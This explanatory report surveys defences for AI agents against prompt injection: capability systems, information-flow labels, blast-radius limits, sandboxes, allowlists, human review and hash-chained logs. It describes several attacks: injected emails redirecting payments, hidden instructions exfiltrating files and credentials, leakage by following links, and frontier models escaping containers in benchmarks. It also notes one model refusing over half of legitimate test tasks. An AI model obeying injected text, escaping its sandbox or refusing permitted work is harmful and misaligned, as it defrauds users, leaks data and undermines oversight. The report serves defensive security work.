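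1. A planner sees only the request and the tool descriptions. It commits to a list of up to ten calls, including one payment. No later component can add, remove or reorder a write.
2. A reader looks up the email and the order, using only read tools.
3. If the plan left an argument blank, a binder picks from values that code has extracted from the results. For authority arguments, code offers only values that also appear in the request.
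4. A mediator, which is ordinary code, compares each authority argument with the request. The match must be exact, so an amount of 1 does not pass because the request mentions 100.

The same small model acts as planner, reader and binder. It also writes any free text, such as the body of a message, and the final answer to the user. The mediator rejects the fraudster's account number because the manager never stated it.

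Xu and colleagues give two guarantees:

- **Committed writes.** The write calls that run are the first part, or all, of the list that the planner committed to before any model read a tool result, and they run in the same order.
- **Request grounding.** Every authority argument of every write that runs is either a value stated in the request or a value that the user confirmed.

A "stated" value here means an email address, bank account number, web address, date, quoted string or number in the request, or any run of up to eight tokens from it.

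Confirmation is a weak point. If the manager types only "Pay the latest carton invoice", the request contains neither an amount nor an account number, so CapLite prompts the manager to confirm them. A manager who approves the fraudster's account number sends the fraudster the money, and both guarantees still hold. Request grounding also doesn't ensure that each value is used in the right place. If a request names two accounts for two payments, the guarantee permits either account in either payment.

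Even with these guarantees, injected text can change what the reader looks up, although the mediator checks the destination of every read, so an attacker can't make the agent fetch an arbitrary web address. Injected text can also change dates, the body of a message and the final answer. A carton invoice could therefore lead the agent to tell the manager that the supplier has changed banks and that somebody should update the register. The fraud would then continue through the manager, even though the payment software had worked correctly.

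CapLite also depends on honest and clear tool descriptions. Xu and colleagues had a model independently label the 74 tools in their test, and it agreed with the derived policy on which were read tools and which were write tools. A company's own tools may have less clear descriptions. "Return" is on the list of read verbs, presumably because many descriptions begin "Return the list of...". Under the published rules, a tool called "return_payment" with the description "Return a payment to a customer" would count as a read tool, and the reader could use it after reading a hostile email.

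### What the protection costs

Xu and colleagues tested CapLite on 15 open-weight models, 13 with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters and two with 32 and 35 billion. They used AgentDojo, a standard test with simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks. They combined its 97 legitimate tasks with injected goals to make 929 attack cases per model.

CapLite has been compared with CaMeL and with three systems in which the agent's own model writes the rules. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a list of permitted tool calls. In IPIGuard it writes a graph of planned calls, and in DRIFT it writes an expected sequence of calls with a checklist for their arguments.

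| Defence | Attack success | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 3.12% | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 1.54% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0.00% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

The two most secure systems completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens, because it repeatedly called models to repair broken programs. CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent.

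The main attack was a fixed text, which matters less for CapLite than for a defence that depends on a model's judgement, because CapLite's result should follow from its design if the code is correct. The researchers also wrote two attacks specifically against CapLite. One tried to leak data through a web address, and the other planted a record with the same description as the one the user wanted. Both failed in all of their 272 combined attempts. That result excludes an injected goal that only asks for a sentence in the final answer, because CapLite doesn't defend against that.

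In tests on eight of the models, removing the mediator raised utility without attack by 5.6 percentage points but allowed 106 of 7,432 attacks to succeed. Letting the planner add writes after reading the results allowed 53 attacks. Both parts of the design are therefore necessary. The mediator accounts for only part of the lost utility. In 43% of CapLite's failures on legitimate tasks, the planner had chosen the wrong writes or missed some. Only about 8% of the failures came mainly from a request for confirmation, which the test counted as a failure because nobody was there to answer.

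CaMeL's losses also came largely from the models, which often failed to write a working program. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of attempts produced no runnable program, and with one model 68% did not. With Gemma-4-12B, which usually wrote valid programs, CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 41.2% for CapLite and 81.4% for the undefended agent. CaMeL's programs can loop over a list of invoices or branch on what they find, which CapLite's fixed plan can't do.

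A more able model should therefore lose less under CaMeL, and tests on frontier models partly support this. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents, each running CaMeL:

| Model | Utility without attack: no CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attack success: no CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
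| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 legitimate tasks, perhaps because the test environment looked like an attack. On the other 45, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. In a second test on industrial maintenance, GPT-5.5 lost about five points with CaMeL and Fable 5 lost about 21, so the loss varies a lot even among the best models. Smaller commercial models look more like those in the CapLite study. In *AutoDojo* (2026), another extension of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the utility of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.2% to 28.1%.

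For these frontier results, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies, so it protected the plan but not the values in the calls. In that configuration, the program above would still pay the fraudster's account. Adding policies would close this gap but would probably reduce utility somewhat. CapLite's own tests did not include a frontier model.

CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's utility by 13 points in the first test and prevented no attacks, because none succeeded without it. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition. A company would use CaMeL with such a model to stop attackers who adapt, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often it would stop them.

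### Policies written by the agent's own model

Progent keeps more utility than CaMeL or CapLite because its rules adapt to each task. The agent's model reads the user's request and writes an initial policy, and ordinary code checks every tool call against it. After each tool result, the model may propose a new policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy only removes permissions, it takes effect automatically. If it adds any, someone has to approve it unless the company has configured an automatic answer.

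This prevents permissions from growing without approval, but the first policy may still be wrong. Suppose the manager types "Process this week's invoices". The model can't yet know the account numbers, so it might write a rule that allows payments of up to $20,000 to any account. The fraudster's $8,400 payment fits that rule and needs no new permission, so the solver doesn't report it.

Shi and colleagues found that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and that only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Xu and colleagues got much worse results with 15 mostly small models. The policies let attacks through on 14 of them, including 132 of 929 attacks on Qwen3-32B. Yet the same policies blocked 25% to 77% of the write calls that the agents attempted under attack, and were strict enough in places to impair legitimate work.

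Larger models did not write safer policies in this test. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. The larger models also followed injected instructions more often when they had no defense. These results don't show that the trend holds for frontier models, which resist injection far better. Even with a frontier model, though, a mistake in a list of permissions can still admit an attack, whereas a mistake in a CaMeL program usually makes the task fail, because the interpreter enforces policies that people wrote.

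According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a translation of the user's words into a formal policy is correct only if the two agree on whether to allow each action in every situation the system could reach. Nobody can check this directly because the words are ambiguous. Existing systems mostly rely on a model's translation without validating it.

### Narrower agents need simpler rules

People can write the policy themselves if the agent's job is narrow enough. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model. They recommend giving up some generality instead. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe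 six patterns, which the carton company could use as follows:

| Pattern | Use at the carton company | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the result | The agent can't respond to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any email | An email can change the values in those calls |
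| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice | A file can pass itself off as an invoice |
| Two models | A model without tools extracts the details from the email | The extracted details can be false |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | An email can change the text of outgoing messages |
| Context minimisation | Software removes a supplier's question before the model writes the reply | The question still influences what the agent looks up |

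The map-reduce pattern can limit what an attacker gains. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and forward them to the accounts department, using a separate reader for each file. A malicious file can trick its reader into labelling it an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent handles other files. The attacker could get the same result by sending a realistic fake invoice. The agent is useful and fairly safe, but a person or another system still has to decide whether to pay.

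### When every label becomes "untrusted"

Labels only become more restrictive as data combine, and a model combines everything in its context. Nobody can yet determine reliably which inputs shaped a particular output, so it is safest to assume that every output carries the labels of all the inputs. After the purchasing agent reads its first supplier email, all its output is untrusted. After it first consults the order database, all its output is also secret. Because of this accumulation, which researchers call label creep, a strict policy would then block every payment and every email to a supplier for the rest of the session.

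In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how far the arrangement of agents can limit the spread of sensitive data. They simulated agents passing data to each other, without using language models, and calculated the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some. Longer tasks made the spread worse in every arrangement where some agents had to pass data through others. With four sensitive calls in a task of 20 calls, routing everything through one coordinator raised the share by about five percentage points over the ideal arrangement.

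Labels spread less when agents were linked directly, when there were more agents, and when only a few of them had the sensitive tools. But the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents, and even the ideal arrangement didn't stop the labels from spreading. The simulation counts labelled calls, not failed tasks, so it doesn't show how much useful work a real company would lose.

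FIDES limits label creep within a single agent. When a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In tests by Costa and colleagues, it stopped every AgentDojo attack with suitable policies in force. Under those policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. Those models are old now, but the comparison shows that hiding data can recover some tasks that strict labels would block.

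Some tasks still need an exception. Declassification releases particular secret data, for example by giving a supplier its own order total. Endorsement lets a system treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. When the carton supplier really changes banks, a clerk can phone a number already on file, confirm the new account and enter it in the register. The clerk's check is the endorsement, and later payments can use the register without depending on the email.

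Designers have several ways to keep exceptions from becoming loopholes:

- **Restrict the form of the answer.** FIDES can make a quarantined model reply only in a set format, such as a date or a yes or no. An instruction won't fit in such a reply, but a false answer will, and a fraudulent account number fits perfectly well in a number field.
- **Set a limit in advance.** *APPA* (2026), another system for labelling agents' data, checks each relabelling against a ceiling that somebody declared beforehand. A classifier that an attacker has fooled can't relax a label beyond that ceiling.
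- **Allow one exact release.** *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, ties a release to one sender, recipient, payload and version of the source data, and permits it once. This works much like a capability. It can't control what the recipient does with the data afterwards.
- **Ignore exceptions that untrusted data triggered.** In the formal language of Garby and colleagues, an endorsement has no effect inside a branch that untrusted data selected. Otherwise, an email could determine when its own contents became trusted.

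A digital signature can support an exception, but it only establishes who sent a message. A fraudster who has taken over the carton supplier's mailbox might be able to send a correctly signed request to change the account. Human approval is weakened by fatigue, as the CaMeL paper acknowledges, and experience doesn't fully protect against it. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag.

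### Several agents and several users

The Five Eyes agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, but the labels that mark data as untrusted can be lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. An entry in the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator handled that text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner read the injected instruction and added the email to its plan.

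Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the larger test worked this way. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the labels stay attached to the data as it moves. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The change lowered GPT-5.5's utility by about seven more points and Fable 5's by about one.

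Companies also have several users with different rights, so "trusted" and "untrusted" may be too crude. In Conflux, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt replace these labels with a list of everyone whose information influenced an action. The action may go ahead only if every person on the list has permission to perform it. If *X* is the set of people who influenced the action, then the permitted actions are

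Permitted(*X*) = the actions *a* such that every person *u* in *X* may perform *a*

Adding a person to *X* can shrink this set but never enlarge it. For example, if Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report, the agent may do so only if Ava and Ben are both allowed to update the record. Conflux takes the permissions from the organisation's existing access-control system, so nobody has to write a separate policy for the agent.

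The carton company's purchasing manager may pay suppliers, while a warehouse clerk may record deliveries but not pay anyone. Conflux's rule is so strict that it blocks any payment the agent bases on the clerk's delivery note. Like Willison and Bista's rule, it also blocks any payment that a supplier's email has influenced. The company could give the clerk permission to pay, but that would violate least privilege. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have specified a way for one person to delegate a single narrow right to another, but have not yet enabled it in the running system.

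Changing the order of work can sometimes help. If the manager wants the agent to send an approved payment and also summarise new email, the agent can send the payment before reading the email, or read the email in a separate branch. No order will work when an action needs information from someone who isn't allowed to perform that action.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action under this rule exceeds the rights of anyone who influenced it, if five assumptions hold. Every action must pass through the check, the records of influence must be accurate, and the software must apply the rule correctly. The system must also recheck permissions at the moment of action and know who influenced the action. They consider accurate records the most contestable assumption. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as its author, the record omits the attacker.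 An attacker who controls a mail gateway could also withhold the supplier's warning about a fraud and deliver only the genuine invoice, leaving no attacker-written text for the system to label.

The proof is about whether a type of action is permitted, so it doesn't show that a particular recipient or amount is safe. There is also little practical evidence so far. The AgentDojo runs for Conflux only read data, so they don't show whether Conflux stops harmful actions in use or how much legitimate work it blocks.

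## How can the damage from one agent be limited?

Checks on individual tool calls sometimes fail, for instance because a policy is wrong or a manager confirms the fraudster's account number. So engineers also limit an agent's blast radius, the most harm it can do before somebody stops it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of a deployment into the chance of a failure and the damage that failure could do. Training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance, but the potential damage grows as agents become more capable and companies give them more access.

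### The blast radius of a purchasing agent

Suppose the carton company's agent also pays European suppliers, in euros. It usually makes three or four of these payments a day, but nothing prevents it from making 20 an hour. A fraudster gains control of it and has it send €2,000 at a time to an outside account until staff notice six hours later. The loss is the number of payments per hour (*r*), times the value of each (*v*), times the hours until someone stops the agent (*t*):

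*r* × *v* × *t* = 20 × €2,000 × 6 = €240,000

Now suppose the payment service caps this agent's payments at €10,000 a day. The fifth payment reaches the cap within 15 minutes, and the company loses €10,000 whether staff notice after one hour or six.

A daily cap limits how fast money can be lost, but somebody still has to detect the loss. If the cap is *C* and the attack touches *D* calendar days, the loss is at most *C* × *D*. With a cap of €10,000, a six-hour attack that runs past midnight could therefore cost €20,000, unless the service applies the cap to any 24-hour period. If nobody notices for 30 days, the company could lose €300,000.

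Other controls change other parts of the sum:

| Control, used alone | What it changes | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | €240,000 |
| At most two payments an hour | Rate | €24,000 |
| At most €500 per payment | Value of each payment | €60,000 |
| An alarm that stops the agent within an hour | Time | €40,000 |
| A credential that works for one payment | Number of payments | €2,000, if the agent can't get another credential |
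| A daily cap of €10,000 | Total | €10,000 |
| Payments only to registered accounts | Who receives the money | Up to €240,000 in overpayments, which honest suppliers may return |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A cap in the harness counts only the payments that pass through that harness. If a company runs five copies of the agent, each with its own €10,000 cap, and the same email takes over all five, the company can lose €50,000. The payment service should therefore also cap total payments from the bank account. A cap on the total also works when an attacker splits a large invoice into small payments. But it will delay genuine payments on a busy day, and an attacker could use up the allowance to cause such delays.

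Some harms don't appear in the payment total. In a hypothetical case from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent renews an expiring document-signing subscription so that it can continue its work. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but the company now has a contract that nobody authorised. OpenAI suggests asking what is the most consequential outcome an agent can complete before it needs another independent decision, and for this agent the answer includes signing contracts.

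The harm from leaked data is even harder to add up this way, because it depends on who reads the data, and the company can't take it back. One email can hold every price the company pays, so a limit of 20 emails an hour hardly helps. Requiring approval before the agent sends anything may not prevent a leak either, because the agent has already read the data, which may leave by another permitted route. It is better to limit how much the agent can read and where it can send it. An agent handling one invoice needs to see only one order, and if the database returns only that order, the agent has much less to leak.

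### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts what an agent's code can reach on the computer where it runs. The common kind is a container, in which the operating system gives a group of programs a restricted view of files, network and other programs. All containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and separate software called a hypervisor divides the hardware between virtual machines. A program that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor.

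Agents have become good at escaping from containers. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) built 18 tasks, each with a known weakness they had planted, ranging from careless settings to kernel flaws. They placed the containers inside virtual machines for safety, told each model to escape, and counted an attempt as successful if the model read a particular file outside the container. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in about half of its attempts, but never on the two hardest levels. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had a token budget 40 times as large and solved every task at least once in five attempts. The sandbox crashed in all 14 of its failed attempts, which would probably attract attention in a real company.

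The models knew that escape was the goal and nobody was monitoring them, so these rates don't measure the chance of escape from a well-maintained container. But the weaknesses that were easiest to exploit were settings that developers get wrong in practice, and many attempts with the earlier models cost about a dollar. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat ordinary container isolation as insufficient by default. They cite NCSC advice to use a hypervisor at minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

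Even that minimum may not be enough for the most capable models. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who found that GPT 5.6-Cyber could defeat an off-the-shelf virtual machine. Every extra feature, even a display, adds code that the agent can attack, so a stripped-down virtual machine is safer than a general-purpose one. An agent that can't run code at all has far fewer means of attack, and the purchasing agent has no obvious need for a command line.

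Anthropic uses different sandboxes for different users. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a hardened container whose files last for one session. Claude Code runs on a developer's machine, where a lighter sandbox lets it write only in the project folder and blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, because Anthropic doesn't expect an office worker to judge whether a shell command is safe. The standard components have held up in all three products, and the failures came from software that Anthropic had built around them. The virtual machine's isolation also prevents customers' security software from monitoring what happens inside it.

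### Rules for outbound traffic

Outbound rules determine which addresses the agent's software may contact. Companies usually write them as an allowlist and block everything else. The purchasing agent's list might contain only the mail server, the order database and the payment gateway. If the model then tried to follow an instruction to upload the company's orders to a website, the upload would fail.

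Approving a network address may allow more than the approver intended. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. Outside researchers planted a file in a user's folder, with hidden instructions and an access key for an attacker's account on that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The network check allowed the upload because the address was on the list. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address, and Cowork allows requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session's own token.

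An agent can also leak data through the choices it makes. In a 2026 post, Willison describes a hole that Ayush Paul found in Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool refused addresses that Claude had composed itself, but it followed links on pages it had already fetched. Paul made a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links one letter at a time. Anthropic has since closed the hole. Lampson's 1973 program used the same idea when it encoded data in the bill it sent. For the purchasing agent, the obvious route is email, so the mail server should send the agent's messages only to addresses on the supplier register.

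A single oversight can defeat a limit that otherwise works. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one common command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack that exploited this gap. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys on the user's machine and send them out through the exempt command.

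The paper identifies two broken principles. The agent violated least privilege because it had access to more commands than it may have needed, with no restrictions on their arguments. The secret keys could also flow to an unknown server because nothing tracked them. Blocking a list of dangerous commands fails if the list misses one. Blocking all traffic except to listed addresses is more robust because nobody has to know what every command can do, but the block must cover every kind of traffic. The attack couldn't have stolen the keys if they had been stored where the agent couldn't read them.

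### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

If the purchasing agent logs in as the purchasing manager, the bank can't tell which of them made a payment, and the company can't shut out the agent without also shutting out the manager. The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and refusing any agent or key that isn't on a register. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should ultimately have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend.

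An identity establishes who is acting, and a credential gives access. OpenAI recommends starting each task with a token that records who asked for the work and what it may involve, then exchanging that token for narrower credentials as the work proceeds. For the carton invoice, this could work as follows:

1. The manager asks for payment, and a credential service opens a task for that invoice in the agent's name.
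2. The payment gateway matches the invoice to an order for $8,400.
3. The credential service gives the gateway a credential for one payment of $8,400 to that supplier, valid for five minutes.
4. The gateway makes the payment and the credential expires. The model never sees it.

An attacker who takes over the model can't steal a credential that never enters its context or its sandbox. In February 2026, Anthropic tested an agent that could reach credentials. A researcher sent an employee a phishing email with a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that check whether an action matches the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access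 and outbound traffic would have stopped the theft.

If an agent has to see a credential, Willison recommends using one for an account that has a strict spending limit and isn't used for live systems.

A narrow credential can still allow actions it shouldn't. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, discusses an agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call, but not whose reservations it could change. CoSAI also wants permissions to narrow each time one agent delegates work to another. Deciding how narrow to make them is easy for an agent handling an invoice and much harder for a general assistant. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one item in a project tracker, then to summarise it. The first task needs permission to write in a single comment box, and the second needs different permissions. Starting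 afresh for each task is secure but erases what the agent has learned. If the permissions are changed midway instead, untrusted text may already be in the agent's context.

Short-lived credentials also reduce *t* in the blast-radius sum, but OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A service may still hold a valid token after the agent has stopped, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way. The company needs to do both before it can assume the losses have ended.

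### Keeping agents apart

Segmentation divides a system so that a compromise in one part doesn't spread. The Five Eyes agencies describe a hypothetical support agent that uses an outside scheduling tool and relies on permission checks made at start-up. An attacker who compromises the tool gains access to customer accounts, then to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Separate networks and credentials would confine the attacker to the first agent.

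The carton company could use one agent to read email and another to request payments. The first would have no access to the gateway, and the second would receive only an order number, which the gateway would check. A fraudster who took over the first agent could then choose which genuine order to pay early, but not where the money goes.

Agents in separate sandboxes can still influence each other through anything they share. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who warns that hijacked agents could pass instructions through email, Slack and shared documents, as agents in separate sandboxes did through a shared package cache in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Anthropic staff created a similar risk on a small scale when, after the phishing test, they posted the working prompt on the company's internal Slack. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so they added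 a marker to the thread that would help them notice if an agent picked it up.

### Willison's rule and the Rule of Two

Limiting permissions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attack like ForcedLeak, which sent Salesforce customer data to an outside server, needs all three. Willison considers filters inadequate because catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. The reliable solution is to remove one of the three, usually most easily the ability to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, does this by restricting outbound requests with fixed rules. It doesn't stop injected text from distorting an answer, and OpenAI's head of security said it removes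 some functionality and isn't meant for everyone.

Willison's rule is about stolen data, so it doesn't cover the fraudulent carton payment, which needs only a hostile email and the power to pay. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrusted input.
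- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work without human approval or another reliable check. The purchasing agent has all three. Removing A would mean reading email only from trusted senders, which fails if a fraudster takes over a supplier's mailbox. Without B, it couldn't use the company's bank account. The practical choice is to restrict C, so that the agent can read email, match orders and draft payments, but can't send them without approval or another reliable check.

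An agent may also change its properties during a session. For example, it could look up a delivery on the web, then lose its outbound access before opening the order database. It must not regain that access during the session, because text from the website remains in the model's context.

Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes, excessive permissions or false answers. Meta also treats outside text as the source of the compromise. One of its examples is a coding agent that reads only trusted sources and may change live systems with little human intervention. This keeps out a fraudster's instructions but doesn't protect against a model with a backdoor or misaligned aims.

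### How well people review an agent's actions

Meta's rule leaves the hardest cases to human approval, which depends on how carefully people review each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions also start with the permission checks turned off.

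Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While they worked on a coding task, the research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

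Fatigue explains part of this result, but most testers approved the command even early on. They might also have been more careful with a real project, since nothing of their own was at risk in the test environment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer unattended sessions. Willison finds the case against constant prompts convincing, but asked for more independent confirmation that auto mode is safe. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported, particularly because it didn't check file edits.

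Even a poor reviewer can reduce a repeated loss. Suppose a clerk must approve each €2,000 payment, catches each fraudulent one with probability 13.6%, and stops the agent at the first catch. On average, about six fraudulent payments get through, costing roughly €12,700. If the clerk is tired and catches only 5%, the cost rises to about €38,000. These figures assume that each decision is independent, which is optimistic, because a clerk who accepts the first fraudulent payment may well accept others like it. Review helps less when a single action does all the damage. With a 13.6% catch rate, the clerk would miss an email containing the company's prices 86% of the time, and catching a later email would not undo the leak.

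Companies can ask for approval less often by making routine actions safe to run without it. Claude Code's sandbox, where actions don't need individual approval, cut permission prompts by 84%. People may also review a whole plan more carefully than single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though perhaps plans contain more to object to. Even with auto mode on, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

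The carton company could set rules in its payment gateway that send a clerk only payments above $10,000, new contracts and changes to the supplier register for review. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect and its destination, so the clerk's screen should display the old and new account numbers from the company's records instead of the model's summary. With a few such requests a week, the clerk has time to phone the supplier. The company could also occasionally add fake requests, as Anthropic's vendor did, to find out how many its staff catch.

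## Can the record of what an agent did be trusted?

If a fraudulent payment gets past the carton company's limits, staff will need to check a log to find out which payments the agent made, who approved them and what the agent had read, partly so they can reverse the payments that are reversible. In most agent systems the harness writes that log, and anyone who controls the harness can make it write false entries. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

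Programs can add entries to an append-only log, but nobody can change or remove one without detection. The methods for building such a log are old and require few resources. Making sure the log includes everything the agent did is harder.

### Linking entries with hashes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, and for a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

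*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment in dollars, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first payment uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Payment | Sum before dividing | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carton supplier, $8,400 | 7 × 0 + 8,400 = 8,400 | 424 |
| 2 | Courier, $2,150 | 7 × 424 + 2,150 = 5,118 | 133 |
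| 3 | Label printer, $640 | 7 × 133 + 640 = 1,571 | 574 |

Suppose someone changes the courier payment to $150 to hide $2,000. The sum for entry 2 becomes 3,118, which gives a hash of 127. The log still has 133, so anyone who repeats the calculation finds the change. If the forger also replaces 133 with 127, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash should now be 532 and the log has 574. The forger has to redo every later hash as well.

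(The toy function would not protect a real log, because changing a payment by exactly $997 leaves its hash the same. SHA-256 has no known shortcut of this kind.)

A forger who controls the whole log can recompute every hash. The forged chain of 424, 127 and 532 is internally consistent, but the real chain ends in 574. Someone out of the forger's reach must already have a record of that last value to catch the forgery.

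### Lodging the newest hash with someone else

Giving the newest hash to an independent party is called external anchoring. The carton company could send the hash to its outside auditor every evening. The auditor learns nothing about the payments from a SHA-256 hash, but can later check whether the company's log still produces it. A forger could still rewrite entries added since the last anchor without being detected, so anchoring more often leaves fewer entries exposed.

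*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the final entry because, in the paper's design, each entry stores only the hash of the one before, so no entry stores the hash of the last. The chain also missed every fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so only a comparison with an anchored hash revealed the fork.

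They also compared places to put the anchor. They considered a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. Two firms that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the date, or a public log. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one, at the fees they assumed. The carton company probably needs only the auditor.

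An auditor who wants to check one payment against a chain's newest hash needs every later entry too. A Merkle tree avoids this. The company hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. Eight entries give eight hashes, then four, two and one. To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the company supplies that entry and three hashes: entry 4's, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them and compares the result with the anchored root. For a million entries, 20 hashes are enough.

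Agent Flight Recorder builds a tree for each batch of events and then chains the roots. If *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, the value it anchors is

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

A missing batch therefore breaks the chain.

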